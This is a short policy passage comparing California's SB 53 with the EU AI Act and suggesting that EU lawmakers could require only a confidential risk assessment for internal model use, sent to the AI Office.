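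California adopted SB 53 even though OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. That is only weak evidence that Europe could do the same without losing research, because SB 53 mostly requires large developers to formalise practices they had already adopted voluntarily. The AI Act's duties are heavier and come with model testing. EU lawmakers could give companies less reason to leave by copying California more closely and requiring only a risk assessment for internal use, with a confidential summary sent to the AI Office. The AI Office would then know that the model existed but would have to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous it was.
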